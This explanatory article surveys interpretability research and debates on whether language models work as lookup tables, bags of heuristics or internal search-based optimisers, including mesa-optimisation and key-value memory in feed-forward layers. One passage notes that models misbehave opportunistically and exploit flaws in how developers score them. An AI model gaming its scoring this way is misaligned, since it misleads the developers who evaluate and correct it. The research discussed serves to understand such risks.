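# Are large language models lookup tables or search-based optimisers? What interpretability research has found

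## What would it mean for a language model to be a lookup table or a search-based optimiser?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. They choose the network's structure and training procedure, but not the method the trained network uses to answer a question. To learn that method, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations, which is the work of a field called mechanistic interpretability.

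Guesses about how a language model produces its output run between two extremes. At one extreme, the network is a lookup table, which stores answers and returns one when the input matches. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, liken this to "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in a 1981 paper. Blockhead passes for intelligent because it contains an enormous table of inputs and outputs. At the other extreme, the network is a search-based optimiser, which generates possible outputs, scores them against an objective represented inside it, and returns the best. Such a network would have something close to a goal of its own, which is why people who work on AI safety care whether language models work this way.

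### One forward pass

Text enters the network as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000. A forward pass is one run from those tokens to a prediction of the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the transformer as a set of parts that write to a shared channel. The network replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers), and this vector starts off the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. After L layers the stream holds

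h(L) = h(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + [A(2) + M(2)] + … + [A(L) + M(L)]

where h(0) is the starting vector, A(k) is the contribution of the attention heads in layer k, and M(k) is the contribution of that layer's feed-forward part.

An attention head moves information between positions. At the current position it forms a "query" vector, compares it with a "key" vector at every position so far, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to combine information from those positions and bring it to the current one. In "The capital of France is", a head working at "is" can fetch information from "France". The feed-forward layer, or MLP, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function to get the activities of its neurons, and multiplies these by a second matrix to get its contribution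 to the stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

At the last position, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Ordinary software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The number of layers is fixed, so the network has the same number of sequential steps per token for a hard question as for an easy one, which leaves few steps for anything like a search.

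### Why a literal table cannot fit

A table with an entry for every ten-token context would need 50,000¹⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁷. The largest models have roughly 10¹² parameters, though leading developers almost always keep the exact counts secret (Nikolić, 2026, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*). That is about one parameter for every 10³⁵ ten-token contexts, and real prompts often run to thousands of tokens.

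The table would still be too large if it left out the gibberish that nobody will ever type, which makes up nearly all of those contexts. If only twenty tokens were plausible at each step, there would still be about 10¹³ plausible contexts of ten tokens and 10²⁶ of twenty.

Engineers do build stores of this kind outside the network. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, kNN-LM, which pairs a trained model with a separate database of contexts and the tokens that followed them. Even kNN-LM uses the nearest stored contexts rather than requiring an exact match. Older n-gram models, which count how often word sequences occur, limit the number of possible sequences by keeping them short.

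The count rules out a table for everything, but models can and do store a great deal. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which models reproduced fragments of their training text word for word. How much a model can memorise depends on its size, and Nikolić uses this to estimate parameter counts. Larger models are better at predicting the next word of *Alice in Wonderland* and other texts that appear in every training set. Across 19 open models of known size, estimates based on these prediction scores fitted the true parameter counts with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

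The network must compute any answer it has no room to store, using some compressed method. Which method it uses is an open question, and the method may differ from task to task. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model contains a hierarchy of mechanisms, from crude to sophisticated, and that the useful question is which of them handles a given task.

### Four ways to find a route

Consider the task of giving directions across a city.

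A lookup table in the strict sense works like a courier firm's file of route cards, with a card for every trip its drivers have made. When someone asks the way from the station to the hospital, the clerk pulls the card for that trip. If there is no card, the clerk can't answer.

A driver without cards might rely on habits, such as turning towards the destination, preferring wide roads, and heading for the bridge if the river is in the way. Each habit is a heuristic, a small rule that responds to some property of the situation, influences the choice, and is right often enough to be useful. A bag of heuristics is a collection of many such rules that together produce an answer without an overall procedure. This can work very well, but the driver never has a complete route to check.

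In a city laid out as a perfect grid, a fixed algorithm can give directions between any two addresses. It subtracts the coordinates of the start from those of the destination to get, for example, four blocks east and seven north. The same steps work even for pairs of addresses that nobody has ever driven between, and they never require considering a second route.

A search-based route planner draws up several routes, measures each one and returns the shortest. Its criterion for comparing routes is separate from the search procedure, so the same procedure can return a different route if it compares minutes instead of miles.

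These categories overlap. A table that accepts near matches is a kind of heuristic. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for finding shortest paths, is both a fixed algorithm and a search, because it keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the shortest. A sensible planner also uses heuristics to decide which routes are worth measuring. For the trip from the station to the hospital, all four methods can produce the same directions. Correct answers to familiar questions are therefore weak evidence of which method was used, although the methods can give very different answers to unfamiliar questions.

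### What counts as an optimiser

Most of the debate starts from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Good results alone don't make a system an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it runs no optimisation process itself because a human designer did the optimising.

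The learning algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimiser of this sort, because it searches for parameter settings that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If the trained network also searches for outputs that score well on some objective, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta"), and that objective is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to go with good performance in training, so it can differ from the objective that the developers specified. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish it from the behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from what the system does, which even a bottle cap has in a trivial sense.

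People disagree about how broadly to define "search". Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is notoriously hard to define, and that the paper had adopted a mechanistic definition. On a narrow reading, search means generating candidates and evaluating them. Gradient descent and standard route-finding programs clearly qualify, and on realistic problems they can evaluate a very large number of candidates. On a broad reading, search is any general method for solving a wide class of problems. People who prefer the broad reading point out that humans solve hard problems while weighing perhaps a few dozen options, and spend most of their effort on subproblems, constraints and analogies. People who prefer the narrow reading reply that the broad one includes too much, such as solving simultaneous equations by elimination, a general method that finds the right answer without considering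 any candidates.

The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* doubts that there is a sharp line between lookup tables and search-based optimisers. It notes that one could stretch the 2019 definition to cover a single attention layer, since the layer scans many positions and narrows them down, but that this would be uninformative. It compares trained networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through a tree of variations and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. The essay expects these networks to be a messy stack of shortcuts with some search-like pieces, and more such pieces in stronger models.

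The narrow reading is useful because experimenters can test it. If it is correct, the network's activity should contain several candidates, each with some value attached, and the network's choice should follow those values. But a negative result would not rule out every kind of search, because a network could search over constraints or abstractions in a form that does not resemble a list of candidate answers.

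### Solving afresh and solving in advance

Another pair of terms, direct and amortised optimisation, cuts the same territory differently. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the standard formulation. Let x describe a problem (a map, a start and a destination) and let f(y; x) be the cost of a candidate solution y. Direct optimisation solves

y⋆(x) = arg min over y of f(y; x)

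In words: for this particular problem, find the y with the lowest cost. Amortised optimisation puts a learned function g in its place. Training sets the parameters θ of that function once, using many problems:

θ⋆ = arg min over θ of the average, across problems x, of f( g(x; θ); x )

Here training minimises over the parameters to find the setting θ⋆ whose answers have the lowest average objective value. In a common variant, training fits g to known solutions instead. Either way, the answer to a new problem is then g(x; θ⋆), with no further minimising. The word "amortised" comes from accounting and means spreading a cost out. In one case Amos reports, involving a small image model, the learned function handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

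Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* brought the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation into the discussion of AI safety. Millidge classes almost all modern machine learning as amortised. This includes language models, whose forward pass maps the input straight to a distribution over outputs. A chess program optimises directly when it searches a tree of possible moves from the current position. Many strong systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, ran a tree search guided by learned networks that suggested moves and judged positions.

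The function g in an amortised model can be a lookup table, but it can also be a bag of heuristics or an exact algorithm, and it can even contain an optimiser. Amos distinguishes fully amortised models, which don't use the cost f after training, from semi-amortised ones, which do, usually over several rounds of improvement. Engineers build semi-amortised models on purpose, but Millidge frames the mesa-optimiser question as whether ordinary amortised training can produce a direct optimiser inside the function without anyone having built it in.

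### Training, one pass, and a whole answer

Whether a language model searches depends on whether the question is about its training or about the trained model. Training is always a search over parameters, even when the resulting network does nothing but recite. So the fact that an optimisation process produced a model is no evidence that the model itself optimises.

A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop back, so any search inside it must fit within that depth. A full answer takes many passes, and each token the model produces becomes input for later ones. A model could therefore write out three routes, add up the minutes and pick the quickest without any single pass comparing them. Millidge's essay also distinguishes optimisers within a pass from optimisers that span several. Most interpretability experiments are on single passes, and their results do not automatically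 apply to models that reason at length in writing.

### How researchers look inside

Some tools read a network's internal activity without changing it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from this activity, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The logit lens applies the network's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token the network would favour if it stopped there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that readings from early layers can be noisy. Because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, researchers can also apply the matrix to one component at a time. This method, called direct logit attribution, measures how much a single head or neuron raised or lowered a given token's score.

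Other tools change the network's activity and measure the effect. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two prompts and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which transplanting one feed-forward output flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by substituting an average over other inputs. Setting it to zero can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Steering adds or boosts a chosen direction in the network's activity. The best-known case, which Beckmann and Queloz recount, involves a feature, meaning a direction or unit in that activity that stands for one recognisable property. Researchers held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, and when they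 asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

Features are hard to find, partly because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. One way round this is to use a transcoder, a substitute for a feed-forward layer that researchers train to reproduce the layer's output while keeping only a few readable features active at a time. They can then trace how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final prediction, and draw the result as an attribution graph. Barez and colleagues contrast these graphs, which explain one prediction on one prompt, with an older style of circuit research in which researchers look for the smallest set of heads and layers that can reproduce a behaviour across a whole dataset. Either kind of circuit may capture only part of what the network does. An attribution graph also describes the network with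 substitute parts fitted, so researchers need to check it by intervening on the original network.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can succeed on activity with no causal connection to the output, and recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read off how deeply nested each position was, yet on the harder versions of the task, erasing the directions that carried this information did not reduce accuracy. When they instead blocked the single attention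 link from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, against 1.4 points for a randomly chosen link. Further interventions on the head's queries and keys suggested that the nesting information does help to determine where the head attends, so it is more accurate to call that information unnecessary than unused.

Full-sized language models show a similar result. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a probe for truthfulness to test which features changed a model's true-or-false answers. Features chosen only for how closely they aligned with the probe rarely flipped the answers. Features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were flipped the answers nearly three times as often, but still only 17.6% of the time.

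Interventions can mislead too. Ferrando and colleagues describe self-repair, in which later components compensate for a part that researchers have disabled, or ablated. An important part can then appear to do nothing, so an ablation with no effect is weaker evidence that the part is unimportant than it seems.

Showing that a network searches requires even stronger evidence. Suppose a network gives directions one turn at a time, and a probe can read "bridge" from its activity before the first turn. This shows that information about the bridge is present. If replacing "bridge" with "tunnel" inside the network changes the first turn, the network is using a later step to choose an earlier one, which is look-ahead. Neither result shows that the network compares routes. To show that, an experimenter would have to find at least two routes represented together, each with a score, and show that changing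 the scores changes which route the network chooses.

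## Which of the two should training be expected to produce?

Before researchers could examine trained networks in much detail, they tried to work out what was inside them from how training works. Most of their arguments appeared in essays and forum threads, with few experiments behind them. *Searching for Search*, an essay from November 2022, said that people had very little idea which algorithms to expect neural networks to learn. The arguments still matter because they lead to different predictions about experimental results.

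### Search as compression

Hubinger and colleagues made the best-known argument for search. Some tasks require very complicated behaviour, but training tends to favour simple solutions, partly because networks have a limited number of parameters and partly because developers often penalise large parameter values. A search procedure with an objective can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour, because it works out good responses as needed instead of storing them.

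Suppose a network has to output a path through one long, twisting maze. A program that finds a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in this one. A training process that strongly favoured short descriptions could therefore produce a solver for all mazes, even if the network trained on only one. Hubinger and colleagues expected this effect to be largest in tasks like chess and Go, where the details vary enormously but one strategy works throughout. They expected no such effect for a classifier trained on random noise, which has no structure to exploit.

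Language looks like the kind of task that favours search. It is also produced by people, which Hubinger and colleagues list as a separate reason to expect search. People often optimise, so predicting them may require some machinery for reasoning about optimisation. A network with this machinery could also use it to do optimisation of its own.

They also offer a small mathematical model. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Giving the network a search that contributes x bits whenever it runs costs training f(x) bits. Training divides whatever is left among the N situations, so each situation receives

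(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the best design is the x that makes this largest. Take some invented numbers: P is 1,000 and f(x) is 50x. With 10 situations the total comes to 100 − 4x, so the best choice is no search at all. With 100 situations it comes to 10 + 0.5x, and now training should put its whole budget into search, which gives each situation 20 bits where hand-tuning would have given it 10.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that each situation needs its own response is especially doubtful for language. A rule about matching verbs to plural nouns helps in billions of contexts, so the optimisation done in training doesn't have to be divided among nearly as many separate cases as the formula implies.

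The 2019 paper also contains much of the case against its own conclusion. Developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favoured doing the optimisation work during training and leaving the network with "highly-tuned heuristics". They thought a penalty on running time would also favour this.

### What a fixed budget does to the argument

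In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) responds to the compression argument by asking what "simple" means in it. The usual formal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job, which ignores how long the program takes to run. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it is very slow because a list of twenty items has roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

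Developers fix the size of a network's computation before training. Vendrov's example is a budget of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors, towards the best approximate answers possible within that budget. A search would use up steps and memory that a better direct method could have used. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, but Vendrov sees little or no pressure towards short programs in training that would make up for this loss.

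Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate an upper bound on the serial computation in a forward pass of real models. They divide the pass into elementary operations on at most two numbers, then count the operations in the longest chain where each depends on the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each can handle, the bound ranges from 4,490 operations in the smallest model to 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter version. Each operation does very little, so even adding up 4,096 numbers takes a chain of twelve. The true depth could be much lower than the bound, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

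Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. They base this on a result in complexity theory that circuits of very low depth cannot solve a standard class of planning problems, unless some widely believed conjectures are false. That result describes how the difficulty grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't rule out small searches. A transformer does many computations in parallel, so it could in principle score five candidate routes at once without needing much depth.

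The same paper notes that any function can be computed by a shallow circuit that lists the correct output for every possible input. The size of such a table grows exponentially with the length of the input. A transformer has too few layers for a long search and, as the earlier count of ten-token contexts showed, far too few parameters for a complete table.

### Where search might still pay

Vendrov allows several exceptions, one of which is a domain with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcuts for a network to learn. A mild bias towards simplicity could then be enough for training to produce search.

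Evolution is another special case. It matters because humans are the standard example of a search-like system produced by optimisation. Evolution cannot set each connection in a brain individually and has to specify the brain through a much smaller genome, which creates strong pressure for compact designs. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it has no such bottleneck, although Vendrov thinks future training methods might have one.

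The argument also does not address control. A thermostat compares the current temperature with the set temperature and acts on the difference, without searching through candidate actions. A network could contain a similar mechanism, including an internal representation of the outcome it steers towards. Finding that a network does not search would therefore not rule out its having something resembling a goal.

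One commenter objected that search seems central to what humans can do, and that Vendrov should describe an equally capable system that doesn't use it. Vendrov gave the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which plays at a very high level and probably does not evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

### General-purpose search

John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), gave another reply in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. Wentworth uses "search" broadly, for any general method of turning problems into plans. He thought the sceptics were wrong to picture it as producing complete plans and throwing most of them away, which is indeed wasteful.

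The main example is planning a trip to the grocery store. Someone with a full diary starts with the tightest constraint and finds a free slot, which rules out most plans at once. They don't list fifty possible trips and rank them. Shops are everywhere, so the location can wait. The planner then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, and moves the trip to the end of the day.

Choosing the time slot first is a heuristic, and Wentworth argues that there are general ways to produce heuristics. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version, and use that solution as a guide to the full problem. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit is a reasonable guide to which corridor to try next. Such heuristics depend heavily on the environment but much less on the goal. For example, a busy person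 can start from the diary when planning either a holiday or a dentist's appointment.

Search is also recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can be split into a route to Sacramento and a route from there to Seattle, and the same procedure can find both if it accepts any start and destination. Wentworth concludes that training on varied problems should favour one reusable search module that takes its objective as an input. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that agents often face situations where they could not have memorised even a roughly correct response. If failure in those situations is fatal, they directly favour general methods. Wentworth agreed that this was an important omission.

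Vendrov partly conceded the point in the same thread. To Vendrov, general methods for producing heuristics seemed a strong reason to expect something like A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first. But Vendrov thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which can feed their internal state back through the same layers. A transformer can't call the same layer again within a pass, so it would need a separate copy of the search procedure at each depth, which removes much of the saving.

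They did not settle the question of compression. Wentworth argues that a solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary, so it occupies more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov objected that if this were right, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of ten or a hundred, whereas in practice they managed a factor of about two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half its directions free is already very broad, and that the free directions need not line up with individual parameters that an engineer could delete. Much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, which weakens Vendrov's point somewhat, although their developers trained them on far more text.

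This dispute rests on a technical disagreement that could in principle be resolved. Vendrov holds that training favours networks whose parameters are small in total size, and that this differs from favouring short programs. Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that the two might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov accepted that a proof would matter a great deal.

### What gradient descent can reach

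Training proceeds by small adjustments, each of which has to reduce the network's errors given everything else already in place. Both sides have so far treated it instead as a choice among finished solutions. A search algorithm has several parts that depend on one another, and a large share of them may have to be present before any of them helps. If a partial search algorithm doesn't reduce errors, training may never complete it. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability.

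*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* similarly argues that once a network has a partial solution that works reasonably well, refining it is easier than replacing it, even when a simpler solution exists. Training keeps making the easiest available improvement, so the likely result is a combination of shallow circuits.

There are also arguments for the opposite view. Quintin Pope suggested that gradient descent is biased towards general circuits, though he said he was not certain this was correct. He was replying to *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs* (Hebbar, 2022), which asked for little-known work on neural networks. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a mechanism for language models in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*. A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters. When many examples share a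 gradient, the adjustment leads to a solution that they also share. The paper reports that this helps explain how circuits emerge.

If that is right, it counts against rote storage, but it doesn't show that we should expect search. The grid method for giving directions, for example, is completely general and works without comparing routes.

### Lookup tables of small computations

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), the boldest recent statement of the lookup view, is about behaviour. It argues that a language model can do a task when its training data included "sufficiently similar tasks", and fails otherwise. It also argues that models have seen more data than any human but generalise less well from it, so a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than a person's. The essay's example is "chmess", chess with slightly changed rules.

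The theory's meaning depends almost entirely on what counts as "sufficiently similar". In a strict lookup table, only an exact match counts. But if two tasks count as similar whenever the same method solves both, a network that had learned a perfect general algorithm would also fit the theory. Without an independent measure of similarity, the theory implies little about what is inside the network.

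Other versions of the lookup view do describe a language model's internals. In one, the model is a fuzzy table of patterns. Each pattern has a key, the features of a text that it responds to. When a text roughly matches the key, the pattern adds its prediction to the residual stream, and thousands of patterns can do this at once. Supporters think each prediction has to be in a form close to the final output, since a separate translation step for every pattern would take a lot of resources.

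A more ambitious version of the lookup table stores small computations instead of predictions. On this account, a language model holds an enormous collection of shallow circuits, many of which share the same neurons (researchers call this superposition). A quick, highly parallel matching step selects the circuits that suit the input, and one circuit's output can be another's input. This avoids the problem of size, because a circuit for adding two numbers covers far more cases than a list of sums.

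The claim that the circuits are shallow rests on counting serial steps. GPT-3's internal vectors have 12,288 entries. When one is multiplied by a matrix, each entry of the result is a sum of 12,288 products, which takes 14 rounds of adding in pairs. Each of the model's 96 layers runs several operations of about this length in sequence, so the whole model takes several thousand steps, the same order of magnitude as the Gemma ceilings. An ordinary laptop performs that many serial steps in a few millionths of a second.

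Supporters of this account also appeal to how models behave. In 2019, many people in AI safety would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be relentless optimisers. Instead, supporters see models that try one strategy after another and misbehave in ways that look opportunistic and poorly concealed. They acknowledge that models exploit flaws in how developers score them. Stronger models may also turn out to be stronger optimisers. Behaviour is also indirect evidence about mechanism, since a weak searcher and a large bag of heuristics could both behave this way.

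Some supporters argue that a model can carry very little from one step to the next, because each new token holds only around ten bits of information. Critics object that attention also lets a later position read the internal vectors at earlier positions. They are right that more information gets through this way, but it doesn't add depth, because a layer can only use what lower layers have computed. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, information from a late layer can reach an early one only through a token that the model has written.

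Another objection is that shallow pieces can add up to something deep. A logic gate performs one of the shallowest possible computations, yet logic gates together can run any computer program. If the output of one circuit determines which circuit runs next, a large enough collection could carry out a general procedure, including a search. The number of layers still limits how many circuits can run in sequence within one pass. That limit loosens when a model writes out its reasoning over many passes, which complicates the lookup view.

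The number of circuits a network can have is also limited. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, but each independent operation has to be encoded in the parameters, so a network can't have more independent operations than parameters.

### The heuristics hypothesis

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* drops the idea of a lookup table but keeps the idea that a network is made of many small pieces, which it calls heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that the network has learned from its training data. One heuristic might add to the "dog" direction whenever the features for dog ears and a dog snout are both active. Another might respond to "Michael Jordan" by writing "professional basketball player" into the residual stream. The essay's guess is that a single forward pass involves between a thousand and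 a million heuristics.

The title covers two claims, and the author is less sure of the second. The first is that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything a neural network computes, with generalisation coming from new combinations of old heuristics. The second is that learning and combining more heuristics is enough to reach and surpass human-level AI. Neither claim excludes search, but the author expects the steps of any search a network performs to be made up of heuristics.

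This flexibility is a serious weakness, as the essay acknowledges. A large enough bag of heuristics can describe any computation, so the hypothesis fits every possible finding. To make the hypothesis more specific, the essay adds that humans will be able to understand the breakdown, probably with help from AI. That does not follow from the heuristics being simple. A diagram of the billions of simple logic gates in a processor explains very little about the program it is running. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it limited how heuristics combine, for example by requiring each one to depend on only a handful of others.

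The essay also gives a reason to be cautious about the evidence for its view. Interpretability researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so they will tend to report simple rules whether or not those rules produce most of a model's behaviour.

The essay quotes a more definite version from an older remark by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah thought that systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like collections of heuristics that correlate with high reward, and expected these heuristics to become more general as the systems improved, without separating into an objective, a model of the world and a search procedure. This prediction conflicts directly with Wentworth's idea of a reusable module, so experimenters can check it.

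### Mostly amortised, with some direct optimisation

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge argues that advanced AI will probably rely mainly on mappings learned in advance and add direct optimisation where it is worth the extra computation. Planning takes a lot of computation when there are many possible actions, their results are uncertain, or the planner has information about only part of the situation, and most real problems have all of these features.

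Millidge also draws on studies in cognitive science, which suggest that people respond almost automatically when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and plan when a problem is new and they have energy to spare. People switch between these two modes as the task requires, whereas engineered hybrids such as AlphaGo always combine them in the same way.

This forecast is about whole AI systems, and Millidge is more doubtful about search inside a single forward pass. Tree search needs repetition and branching, and a transformer's fixed depth allows little of either. Millidge thinks this makes a powerful internal optimiser hard to build, though larger networks or new architectures could change that. Language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt, perhaps by running a few rounds of an iterative method internally, and this may be an early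 exception.

### What each view predicts inside a network

| View | What a researcher should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Search as compression, and general-purpose search (Hubinger and colleagues; Wentworth) | A search component that serves many tasks, with the objective represented separately | Separate machinery for each task, with no objective that can be swapped |
| Fixed compute budget (Vendrov) | Direct routes from input to output, with search only where a task offers few shortcuts | Candidates compared internally on ordinary tasks that have good shortcuts |
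| Lookup table of shallow circuits | Very many short circuits, of which each input activates a few | Long chains of dependent steps that most inputs share |
| Heuristics hypothesis (*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*) | Simple, readable functions whose combined effect reproduces the output | Behaviour that no readable set of such functions can reproduce |
| Mostly amortised mixture (Millidge) | Learned mappings in most places, with limited search where problems are new or hard | A powerful search running inside single passes, or no search even across many |

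Several of these predictions can be true of the same network. A researcher might find a component that compares three routes using a few hundred simple rules, which would fit both Wentworth's view and the heuristics hypothesis. Wentworth's view makes the riskiest prediction, that an experimenter could replace the objective inside the network, leave everything else unchanged, and the same machinery would optimise for the new objective. On Shah's view, the network would have no separate objective to replace.

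## Do feed-forward layers store knowledge the way a table does?

A model is far too small to store an answer for every prompt, but it could still store a smaller set of phrases and facts. The feed-forward layers are the natural place to look, because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that these layers work as a memory made of keys and values, and most later research on how models store facts builds on that description.

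### Matching keys and adding values

Leaving out some small constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the vector that the layer reads at one token position. Each row of the matrix K is a key and each row of V is a value, so every neuron has one key and one value. Multiplying x by Kᵀ gives a match score for each neuron. The function f turns the scores into coefficients, in the simplest case by replacing negative scores with zero. Multiplying by V then adds up the values, each weighted by its neuron's coefficient.

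Suppose a layer has two neurons and uses vectors of three numbers. The keys are k₁ = (1, 1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1, 1), and the values are v₁ = (3, 2, 0) and v₂ = (0, 2, 3). Suppose also that the three numbers in the output are scores for the words "tea", "coffee" and "cocoa". Neuron 1 alone gives "tea" the highest score, and neuron 2 alone gives "cocoa" the highest score.

If x = (1, 1, 1), both keys have a match score of 2, and the layer's output is

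2 × (3, 2, 0) + 2 × (0, 2, 3) = (6, 8, 6)

"Coffee" gets the highest score, although it is not the top-scoring word for either neuron alone. If x = (2, 0, 0.5), the match scores are 2 and 0.5, the output is (6, 5, 1.5), and "tea" scores highest. If x = (−1, 0, −1), both match scores are negative, so the layer adds nothing.

Only the last case looks much like a strict lookup table, which returns nothing for an unmatched input. In the other two, a weaker match returns a smaller share of the value, both entries contribute, and the result can be an answer that no single entry would produce alone. Engineers had already built memory networks that work almost the same way, except that they use a softmax to make the coefficients sum to one. A feed-forward layer doesn't constrain the sum, so a strong match for one key doesn't lower the coefficients of the others.

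### What the keys matched

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. Each layer has 4,096 neurons with one key each, for a total of 65,536 keys, and they picked 10 at random from each layer. For each of these 160 keys, they scored every opening of every sentence in the training text ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 that matched best. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled patterns such as a shared last word shallow, and patterns such as a shared topic semantic.

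The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 13 matched text that stopped partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 matched text about television programmes. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16.

To read the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the network's final matrix, which ranks the whole vocabulary. They checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that had followed the key's best-matching opening. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rose to as much as 3.5%, against 0.0004% by chance. This is strong evidence that keys and values are connected, but the two usually disagree, even in the layers where agreement is highest. The clearest cases are much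 more table-like. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, which was also the next word in 92% of its key's 50 best matches, as in "owing in large part".

Geva and colleagues also ran the model on 4,000 openings from text it had not trained on. A typical opening activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, which is hundreds of entries at a time. In every layer, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its values in at least about 68% of cases, as "coffee" did above. When at least one value did share the layer's top word, the word was often a very common one like "the", or the opening was only a few tokens long. They suggest that individual neurons might store very common patterns whole, without combining entries.

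Later layers then revise the result. About a third of the model's final predictions were already ranked first in the bottom few layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the top-ranked word, the new one was usually a compromise between the earlier scores and the layer's own, rather than the word the layer alone ranked first.

These results support the looser picture of a fuzzy table of patterns. They give less support to the idea that every entry stores a nearly finished prediction, since only the upper layers showed any sign of that. Geva and colleagues read the keys and values without changing them, so they did not test what any one memory causes. The final matrix may also be the wrong tool for reading the lower layers, which could explain the lack of agreement there.

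### Finding a fact and rewriting it

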